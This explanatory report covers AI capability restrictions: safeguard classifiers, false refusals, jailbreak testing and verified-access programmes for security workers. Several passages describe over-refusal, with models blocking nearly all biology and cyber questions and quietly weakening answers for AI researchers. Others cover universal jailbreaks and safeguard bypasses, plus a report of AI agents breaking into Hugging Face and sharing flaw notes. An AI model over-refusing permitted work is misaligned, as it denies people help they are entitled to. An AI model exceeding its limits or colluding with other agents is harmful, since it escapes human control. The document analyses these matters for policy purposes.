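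The law does less to put defenders first than it appears to. The large software companies all have access, but only 12 of the country's 200 water companies employ anyone who could use it. Parliament could pay a contractor to test the systems of the other 188. The law passes the leak test because a leaked exploit would harm only owners who had not installed the repair, and most of them could recover.

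The scope is narrow. The companies still answer questions about older flaws and help people scan their own systems, and reviewers think 4% of the blocked requests fell outside the rule. The companies treat applicants inconsistently, approving 82% of applications from large firms but 54% of those from equally qualified freelancers. Refused applicants get a written reason within two days and a panel's ruling ten days later. Someone who applies on the first day and wins on appeal therefore has 48 of the 60 days left, compared with three under a 57-day procedure like the one the Supreme Court rejected.

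The law fails the gatekeeper test because all three companies buy identity checks from the same contractor, so anyone the contractor rejects has nowhere else to go. It passes the monitoring test because the companies keep only exploit requests, delete them after 90 days and show them to the police only under a court order. It also passes the expiry test because it lapses after a year unless parliament renews it, though a better version would end the restriction as soon as an equally capable open model appeared.

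Some of the repairs conflict. The companies could treat freelancers more fairly by accepting a record of reported flaws in place of an employer's letter. Suppose this raises freelancers' approval rate to 78%, but also raises the share of attackers who get in from 2% to 4%. Out of 500 attackers, 20 would then get in instead of 10. That increase is probably acceptable here because every flaw concerned already has a fix, but it would be far too large for pathogen design.

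### Whether a balance can last

Even a policy that passes every test could get worse as the people who run it grow more powerful or the people who check them lose interest. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson have a general theory of how societies keep a balance between those who govern and those who check them, set out in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* and summarised in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*. They argue that people need a state strong enough to protect them from each other, and a society organised enough to stop the state from dominating them. Liberty exists in the narrow corridor between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong, where the state and society each grow stronger in response to the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the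 same place.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to AI that can match skilled people at most mental work. They fear that such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, close to tyranny if it gives the state much better surveillance, or close to chaos if it gives private groups abilities that the state cannot control.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models the theory mathematically. Society has capacity x and the state, which an elite controls, has capacity s, each between 0 and 1. The elite wins a conflict if s ≥ x + σ, where σ stands for luck. When the two are evenly matched, a little more capacity is most likely to change the result, so both keep investing. When one is far ahead, the weaker side stops investing and the stronger one has less reason to invest. Capacity also decays at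 a rate δ unless it is maintained, and takes more investment to build from a low level. In the basic version, three outcomes are stable: a despotic state with x = 0, a weak state with s = 0, and an "inclusive" state with both at their maximum.

A balance can last, although Catalyst's *Book Review* calls the corridor "inherently unsustainable". In the model, an inclusive society recovers from small disturbances, and it is the only stable outcome if both sides care enough about the future. Each side must still keep investing enough to offset the decay.

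The model also implies that the same new power can help one country and harm another. Suppose, for simplicity, that a country stays in balance as long as x and s are within 0.15 of each other, and that a new system for licensing AI adds 0.1 to the state's capacity, s. A country with x = 0.6 and s = 0.4 moves into balance, since s rises to 0.5. A country with x = 0.6 and s = 0.7 starts in balance but leaves it when s rises to 0.8. A licensing law that works well in one country could therefore be a serious mistake in another.

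The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes took about 10% of national income in Switzerland, their example of balance, and 5% in despotic Prussia. But they had no figures for Swiss local taxes from that time and inferred them partly from modern ones. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to chart countries' histories, and found that Britain and the United States stayed in the corridor while China left it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. These findings match the book, but the models may have learned the book's conclusions from their training data.

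Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty does not come from "clever institutional design", and the eleven tests can fairly be described that way. On this view, a right of appeal does little good unless freelancers can afford to use it, journalists report the results and some organisation is strong enough to make a company or ministry obey. A government that wants its restrictions to stay within limits might therefore have to fund some of its own opposition, for instance independent auditors and legal help for people whom gatekeepers refuse.

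AI could also remove the balance. In the model, balance is possible only if each side finds it worth the effort to keep up with an equal rival. If AI surveillance made it dangerous enough for people to organise, they would let their capacity decay even if they started out equal to their rival, and the inclusive outcome would no longer exist. Limits on monitoring therefore protect people's ability to enforce the other limits as well as their privacy, because journalists, unions and campaigners will find enforcement harder if they fear that officials read their requests.

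## Whether refusals can be limited to dangerous requests

Software that enforces a rule against only a few kinds of request can still block many others. Developers have become fairly good at recognising dangerous requests when the wording shows the danger, but they do much worse when a student, a doctor and an attacker would all ask the same question.

### How developers make a model refuse

One method is to train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the training examples for biology include real conversations and artificial ones based on threat scenarios. OpenAI trains the model separately from the filters around it so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

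Those filters are safeguard classifiers. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial conversations, then trains a smaller model on them. A classifier trained only on obvious cases might learn to block anything that mentions a virus. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that anyone can download, which was trained on harmful examples paired with very similar harmless ones to avoid this problem.

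A developer can also pass a flagged request to a weaker model, a step called a fallback. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model as of June 2026. The user sees a notice, and an older or less capable Claude model answers. A user flagged by mistake usually gets a worse answer instead of none, and an attacker gets only what anyone could get from the weaker model.

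### What the newest classifiers achieve

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of attacks on a model from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that works in two stages. In the first, a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, screens every conversation with almost no extra computation. Suspicious conversations go to a stronger classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The first stage blocks nothing by itself, so it can have a high rate of false alarms. In an earlier version without the probe, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

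According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new classifier system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

Testers also spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the new system's safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to most of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction. No jailbreak worked on all eight. Testers of the older design had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But the difference could be due to chance. If the new system were no better than the old one, and each attempt were independent, the testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one weakness or none. The evidence for fewer false refusals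 and lower costs is therefore stronger than the evidence for better protection.

These results concern weapons of mass destruction, where the range of forbidden requests is fairly narrow. Cybersecurity is harder. OpenAI found that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biological activity but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

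Blocking 80.6% of forbidden requests protects well against an attack with many steps only if the failures are independent. In that case, an attacker who needs ten forbidden answers, each with a 19.4% chance of slipping through, would get all ten about once in 13 million tries. But a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole class of requests, makes the failures happen together. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, often within hours. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more.

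Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, which removes much of the benefit to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But the jailbreaks the institute found did not seem to make GPT-5.6 worse at hacking.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

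The share of dangerous requests a model is found to catch depends heavily on who writes the test. In OpenAI's own evaluation of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time without any filter. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an independent evaluator, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The two tests used different questions and probably drew the line between safe and unsafe differently. Outsiders therefore learn little from a developer's published catch rate if they can't see the questions.

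### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Because harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier mostly blocks innocent people, just as monitoring mostly flags them. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the figure Anthropic reports for its new system, it would block about 500 harmless requests, and the harmful share would rise to 16%. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could block no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

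A single flag is therefore poor evidence that a user is an attacker. In the first case, a company that suspended every account after one flag would suspend about 50 innocent people for each attacker. OpenAI instead looks for repeated attempts, which are much better evidence against most users but weaker evidence against a virologist, whose honest questions may be flagged every day.

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. The table continues the example with invented error rates for three thresholds.

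| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: block only when nearly certain | 80 of 100 | 500 | 14% |
| Middle | 95 of 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Low: block at the slightest suspicion | 99 of 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops only four more and blocks another 45,000 harmless ones, or 11,250 for each. That could be justified to keep someone from making a pathogen, but hardly to withhold an exploit that has been public for months. If flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, and its answers are good enough that a false alarm is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, those 11,250 false alarms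 are equivalent to 1,125 refusals.

OpenAI's biology tests appear to show a trade-off between avoiding needless refusals and preventing unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 refused 30% of a set of harmless requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1%. But the rate of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%.

Changing how readily a model refuses trades unsafe answers for needless refusals, or the reverse, but better training can reduce both. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, unsafe answers in the same tests fell from 10% to 4%, and needless refusals fell from 15% to 8%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also answers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests.

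Models can also differ greatly in how well they distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never refused on safety grounds. Because the task was a safety check, even refusals to assess toxins hindered the people trying to detect them.

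### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it released Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get past. The company made this margin wider than for any earlier model, and in biology it blocked almost all requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the biology restrictions by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

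The effect on biologists and security workers was severe. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, saw about 8% of its test tasks fall back to the weaker model, mostly science questions. Another, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. The 8% is 160 times the false-refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its new classifiers. Part of the gap exists because the tests contain far more science than ordinary conversation. Most of the rest is probably due to how much each classifier covers. Even a very accurate classifier will affect many people if it covers most of biology, while one that looks for weapons of mass destruction can leave nearly everyone alone.

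Outside pressure can widen the margin further. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and the US government responded with the ban on foreign users. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models, including one with open weights, could find the same flaws. The new classifier may have been necessary to get the model back into service, but it would do badly on the uplift test because it interrupts programmers more often and takes almost nothing away from attackers.

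The margin has since narrowed. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its August tests. Fable 5 could now explain a patient's laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic promised programmers about 60% fewer interventions per session in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. A developer can reduce false alarms by forbidding less, so a fall in interventions doesn't by itself show that a classifier has become more accurate.

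### What users notice

Much of the frustration comes from blocks that users can't explain. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security researcher van de Meer (2026) reports that a safeguard cut off Claude Opus 5.5 during a session with no offensive intent. This had already happened several times while van de Meer was looking for a bug in an operating system. One possible cause is that the classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* confirms that a file or a search result can trigger a block, even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The conversation then moves to a weaker model and stays there until the user switches back, and the old request may then trigger another block.

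Van de Meer still supports the safeguard, and would have worried more if Anthropic had none. Others found it too crude. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told CSO that Fable 5 had switched to the weaker model for routine defensive work on responding to break-ins. Anthropic later listed this kind of work among the harmless uses that its classifiers are not meant to block, so the switch seems to have been an error by Anthropic's own standard.

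*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the fallback rate at about 5% of ordinary requests, and argues that users should compare this with getting the weaker model every time, since Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without safeguards. This is a persuasive answer to some of these complaints as long as the older model remains available on its old terms. It is less persuasive for biologists and security workers, who may get the weaker model for nearly everything they do.

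Users at least knew about these fallbacks. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic also planned to make it less effective at some tasks involved in building advanced AI models, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). This was the narrowest restriction on the model by share of traffic, but it was also the hardest to correct, because someone who doesn't know that a system has refused can't appeal and is likely to blame the bad answer on the model or on their own work.

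### When the answer depends on who is asking

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited:** work such as writing ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use:** writing exploits, or breaking into a system to test it.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that more often serves defence, such as listing the services a network offers to the public.
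- **Benign:** fixing known flaws, for example.

Classifiers can handle requests for ransomware and for routine repairs reasonably well. Anthropic concedes that whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it. The same problem arises in biology, where scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom.

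Wybitul calls this region the grey zone and gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might need it too. A model cannot tell them apart by reading the question more accurately, because the wording is identical. It could ask why the user wants to know, but an attacker can invent a reason.

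Wybitul concludes that the system needs facts from outside the conversation that are hard to fake. Experts would first divide a field into content categories according to how often each piece of knowledge serves harmful ends. Instead of treating a dangerous microbe as one topic, they might separate how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and use the specialised equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since its lists cover the ingredients of certain weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Each category would then have a matching check:

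| Risk | Example in pathogen biology | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Features of viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

When a model began writing an answer in a restricted category, the system would look up whether the user had passed the required check. If not, it would refuse and explain which check was missing. If it was unsure of the category, it could let the model answer but keep a fuller record. Existing classifiers could identify the category. Wybitul also sketches a more ambitious design in which each category of knowledge sits in its own module of the model. An attacker who kept the virology module off to avoid detection would also lose the model's knowledge of virology. This design was untested when Wybitul proposed it.

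The framework still needs a classifier, and one that flags the whole grey zone will stop more people than one that flags only clearly dangerous requests. But a false alarm matters less when the user can resolve it with a single identity check, which Wybitul says costs under $2, and then ask about everything in that category. A biologist whose work falls within Fable 5's safety margin may be blocked on every question unless they join a special access programme.

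Wybitul estimated that checks on all pathogen biology would affect 0.85% of queries, using a million anonymous conversations with Claude that Anthropic had sorted by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "immune" or "neuro". This probably overstates the total, since questions about neurons rarely involve pathogens. On the other hand, the data covered only free and individual paid accounts, so it left out companies that use Claude for drug research. The same method gives 2.98% for all biology, roughly the area that Fable 5 blocked at launch.

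Wybitul thought developers would accept a rate of 0.85% because existing classifiers already refused about 0.5% of queries by mistake. But Anthropic now reports a rate of 0.05%, and 0.85% is 17 times as high. The higher rate may still be acceptable, since a check is a smaller burden than a refusal and the newer classifiers don't resolve grey-zone requests at all.

Wybitul admits several limits. Some harmful projects may break down entirely into pieces that honest researchers need, in which case no category separates the dangerous part. Some checks may be too hard to pass, and a certificate that exists in one country may have no equivalent in another, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one. The system would also link people's real names to their questions, and someone could leak that record or use it to watch them. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder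 knows how to handle a pathogen, but not what they want it for.

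## Whether trustworthy users can be identified

In cybersecurity, AI companies already look for evidence outside the conversation before they loosen a model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme for security workers who are willing to prove their identity. Those workers have a strong reason to join because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's general models block most cyber work.

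### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two schemes. Project Glasswing gave organisations it had chosen access to Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program let vetted applicants use less capable models with fewer blocks. On 6 October, Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers, all of which include its strongest models. The table gives the main rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as they stood in early December. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission to find weaknesses.

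| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Writing exploits and attack tools, breaking into systems with the owner's permission | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
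| Number of users | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security conditions | A second proof of identity at login; new API keys (passwords for programs) at least every seven days | Also a login method that resists fake websites, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks | Also a single company login and managed devices with malware protection |
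| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews | None |

On 15 December, the Defense rules will start requiring users to log in with a method that resists fake websites, such as a physical key, and long-lived API keys will stop working.

Limiting the number of users in a group reduces the chance that one of their accounts will be stolen. If thieves hijacked 1% of approved accounts each year, a full Red Team group of 75 would have a 53% chance of losing at least one, and a Specialized group of 25 would have a 22% chance. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses all its special access until it removes the extra users.

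For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their work, confirm their security arrangements and accept the terms. Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A firm that tests other people's systems can qualify with one outside credential, such as a recent official credit for finding a flaw, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. A smaller firm without one must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. Specialized applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they could not do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review these applications together.

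An outsider could check most of these criteria, which is a strength of the programme. But Anthropic warns that meeting these minimum requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), physical damage, extortion, and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule will miss attackers who don't state their intent.

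Members must let Anthropic retain data about their use, and by default human reviewers check whatever its automated systems flag. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting its trusted-access programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need for it with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to attack it. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated process faced fewer obstacles. More permissive models were available by invitation only.

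In April the company announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. By May the programme had the three levels that responded so differently to the React exploit. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers above the ordinary service. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red provides models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

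OpenAI measured how often its models completed a set of advanced requests at each level, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. Blue made almost no difference because GPT‑5.6 Sol's training leads it to refuse these requests even when no filter blocks them. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with the routine defensive work it is meant for.

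One request in OpenAI's comparison was for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and reads the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. The model refused with ordinary safeguards and with Blue. Even GPT‑5.5‑Cyber refused, but GPT‑5.6‑Cyber answered. A tester might want this program to show an employer what a thief could take from a laptop, and a thief would want it to steal that data.

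Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained about refusals from all the leading models. Daybreak Red addresses that complaint for approved organisations but does little for individuals, who by late November could apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI's guide to the programme explains that Blue on its own leaves the ordinary safeguards in place on the company's newest general models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol. An independent researcher therefore gets looser safeguards only on older models. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for the latest specialised model, GPT‑6 Cyber.

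### Choosing partners or checking everyone

The two companies began with nearly opposite ideas about whom to admit. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members of the public could not apply for this first phase by passing a standard check.

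Choosing partners by hand makes sense when a capability is new and very few people have it. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, the repair reaches hundreds of millions of people, and an AI company can watch 50 customers much more closely than 5,000. The partners had used the model to find at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

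The drawback is that access depends on the company's opinion of the applicant, which applicants will try to influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries but declined to name them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists its priorities for further expansion as essential infrastructure, critical open-source software and safety testing. Without the names, outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic had followed these priorities or had good reason to prefer a new member to an organisation still waiting.

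OpenAI presented its April expansion as an alternative to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) proposes clear, objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, so a two-person security team would face the same test as a multinational. However, attackers can also read the criteria and work towards meeting them.

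OpenAI has not kept strictly to this principle. Its criteria now include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Identity documents can't establish that ability, and the criterion encourages staff to favour well-known firms, which is uncomfortably close to picking winners. Anthropic has moved the other way. Individuals who get Defense Access can use Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model that only about 50 organisations could use in April.

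Both companies use fairly open verification for the lower tier and select applicants case by case for the upper ones. This is sensible because wrongly admitting someone to the lower tier does less damage. But the organisations Anthropic picked for Glasswing in the spring have a head start over those applying now, because they move into the Specialized tier and need no new approval for current models.

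Defenders can also benefit from a restricted model without being vetted for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) points out that the greatest danger comes from people who can instruct a model directly. Anthropic and its partners therefore build products in which Mythos scans a customer's software and the customer sees only the result, such as a list of flaws with suggested repairs. A hospital could use one without employing anybody who would qualify for Red Team Access. The output could still be misused, because a dishonest customer could submit open-source software that other people rely on, and the Firefox experiment showed that models can turn a repair into an exploit. But the customer would have to use another model to create the exploit.

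### A bank, a researcher and a thief

A large bank's red team should qualify for Red Team Access without much difficulty. An administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, with its business registration number and the administrator's photo ID. To show that it takes security seriously, the bank can submit the relevant section of its annual report, a recognised security certificate, or evidence of a programme, at least a year old, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It identifies the team's leader, gives the team's rough size, and confirms that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It can show that the testers are competent with certificates, published research or an edited test report. If the bank counts as critical infrastructure, it also provides its entry in the official register for its industry.

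A big bank has nearly all of this on file and can use Defense Access while it waits for the rest of the review. If it wants to attack the system that moves money between banks, it must apply for the Specialized tier, accept a limit of 25 users and wait for a review with no deadline.

Smaller banks often hire outside testers. The testing firm then has to apply, and it needs a second approval to work on other people's systems. That approval takes about a week. A consultant who works alone cannot apply for Red Team Access as an individual. A one-person firm would need an outside credential in its own name, because firms without such a credential must have two certified testers.

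An independent researcher in a poorer country may live on bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Such a researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual, and needs no separate approval for independent bounty work because Anthropic's rules count it as internal use. The application requires only a description of the work, proof of identity and, ideally, a public profile showing past reports. Anthropic usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn page as evidence.

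Getting access can be quick. Van de Meer applied in September, under the earlier rules, the same day a safeguard interrupted a session, and published an account of the process. But van de Meer has written a technical blog since 2003. A talented 19-year-old who has yet to report a flaw has much less to show, and might need the model to find one. The Reuters report in Claims Journal describes the tier as open to researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities", although Anthropic's own page does not explicitly require one.

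Documents may be another obstacle. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company accepts physical photo IDs from most countries, but not digital or temporary paper IDs, and that applicants may need a phone that can take a live selfie. The researcher also has to pay for a subscription and, on the cheapest plan, buy extra credit to use Mythos.

A researcher's country could also affect the decision. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons for refusing an organisation that include its legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and the risk that someone forces the organisation to hand over its access. These worries are reasonable for a firm whose government could demand its passwords. If the same criteria were applied to individuals, two researchers with identical records could get different answers because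 of their governments, and neither could improve their application. The consistency test measures this kind of gap.

A freelance researcher who is granted Defense Access can get help checking whether a flaw is real, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations with Red Team Access. Companies that pay bounties often want proof that an attacker could use the flaw, and producing some of that proof may count as exploit development. An employee of a bank with Red Team Access can get help with that work, while an equally skilled freelancer must do it by hand or with an open-weight model.

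A criminal who steals an account without special access would have to apply for that access, which means presenting the owner's physical ID, or a good forgery, and perhaps passing a face check. Most thieves will give up at this point.

An account that already has access is a much better target, because its owner has passed verification and the criminal only needs to log in. Until 15 December, a Defense user may still protect an account with a code sent to a phone, and a criminal can build a fake login page that asks for the code and passes it to the real site at once. A stolen API key works for up to seven days. Physical security keys stop the fake login page from working because they respond only to the genuine site. OpenAI already requires its individual members to use one, and its stricter login settings disable passwords and limit the damage from a hijacked session, according to OpenAI's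 *Advanced Account Security*.

A physical key doesn't help much if the criminal has infected the owner's computer and waits for the owner to log in. Anthropic requires protection against malware only in the Specialized tier. Most stolen accounts will probably come from the Defense tier, because it has the weakest conditions and no default limit on the number of users. The thief would get only Defense-level help. An abrupt change in the kind of request might alert whoever monitors the account, but a patient thief who asks for the same sort of help as the owner would be hard to notice.

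### What the checks can establish

An attacker with a clean record and a real job can pass identity, business and background checks and hold professional certificates. An identity check shows that a document is probably genuine and that the applicant resembles the photograph. A business check shows that a company exists. Professional certificates are evidence of skill, and a background check is evidence that the person has not been caught doing certain things.

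Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, 30 using false identities and 20 using their own names. A check that catches 90% of false identities stops 27 attackers and lets 23 through. A perfect check would stop only three more. Once a company has a decent identity check, it will usually gain more by watching what members do than by examining passports more closely.

Knowing a user's identity can deter misuse even when it reveals nothing about intent. The 20 attackers who applied in their own names have given the company evidence that could help convict them, and many would-be attackers will prefer a downloaded model that requires no identification. This deterrence depends on the police being able to reach the person, so it does little against hackers whose government tolerates or employs them. An intelligence agency can also set up a real business with real staff to pass the checks.

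Companies could ask users about permission instead of intent. For Red Team Access, in-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority has approved each test, but this confirmation is only a promise. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service already have to run a command showing that they control the cloud account. A similar check could provide stronger evidence of permission by showing that a user controls the server they want to attack. This would help with requests to break into a live system but not with the React exploit, since anyone can install the vulnerable software on their own machine, pass the check honestly, and use the finished exploit elsewhere.

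Identifying trustworthy users may not be enough, because a model can do something its user never asked for, and checking the user's identity doesn't address that danger. In August OpenAI was investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Axios reports that the agents had created a message board where they left each other notes about flaws. OpenAI says GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was not involved, but acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from both misuse and misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what people intend. It advises members to isolate these models from the internet and sensitive systems.

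### The missing figures

To judge the programmes, outsiders would need to know how many people apply, how many each company approves, how often it wrongly refuses someone, and how many approved users it catches misusing a model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives these figures in its programme description. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams were its plans for the April expansion, and most of the 200 or so Glasswing members in June had joined by selection.

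*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, from July, says Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered a form for reports and appeals. In its December rules, the company advises refused applicants to reapply with stronger evidence. Anthropic reviews its own decision whether they appeal or reapply. Stronger evidence helps someone who forgot to attach a certificate, but not someone who was refused because of where they live and doesn't know it.

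Approval rates by tier, country and size of organisation would be the most useful figures to publish first. They would give attackers little help, and would show whether independent researchers and small firms are being approved. The share of attackers who are approved is harder to measure, but the companies could publish the results of test applications made with false credentials.

A two-day target is good for a planned application but too slow during an attack, so people who first hear about these programmes in an emergency will be served worst.

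### Privacy and accountability

Verification creates two sensitive collections of data, one of which holds people's identity documents and faces. Persona, an outside company, collects and keeps these for Anthropic, which decides how long Persona may keep them. Anthropic's staff can look at the records when necessary, for instance during an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the records or share them for marketing, but will disclose them when the law requires it.

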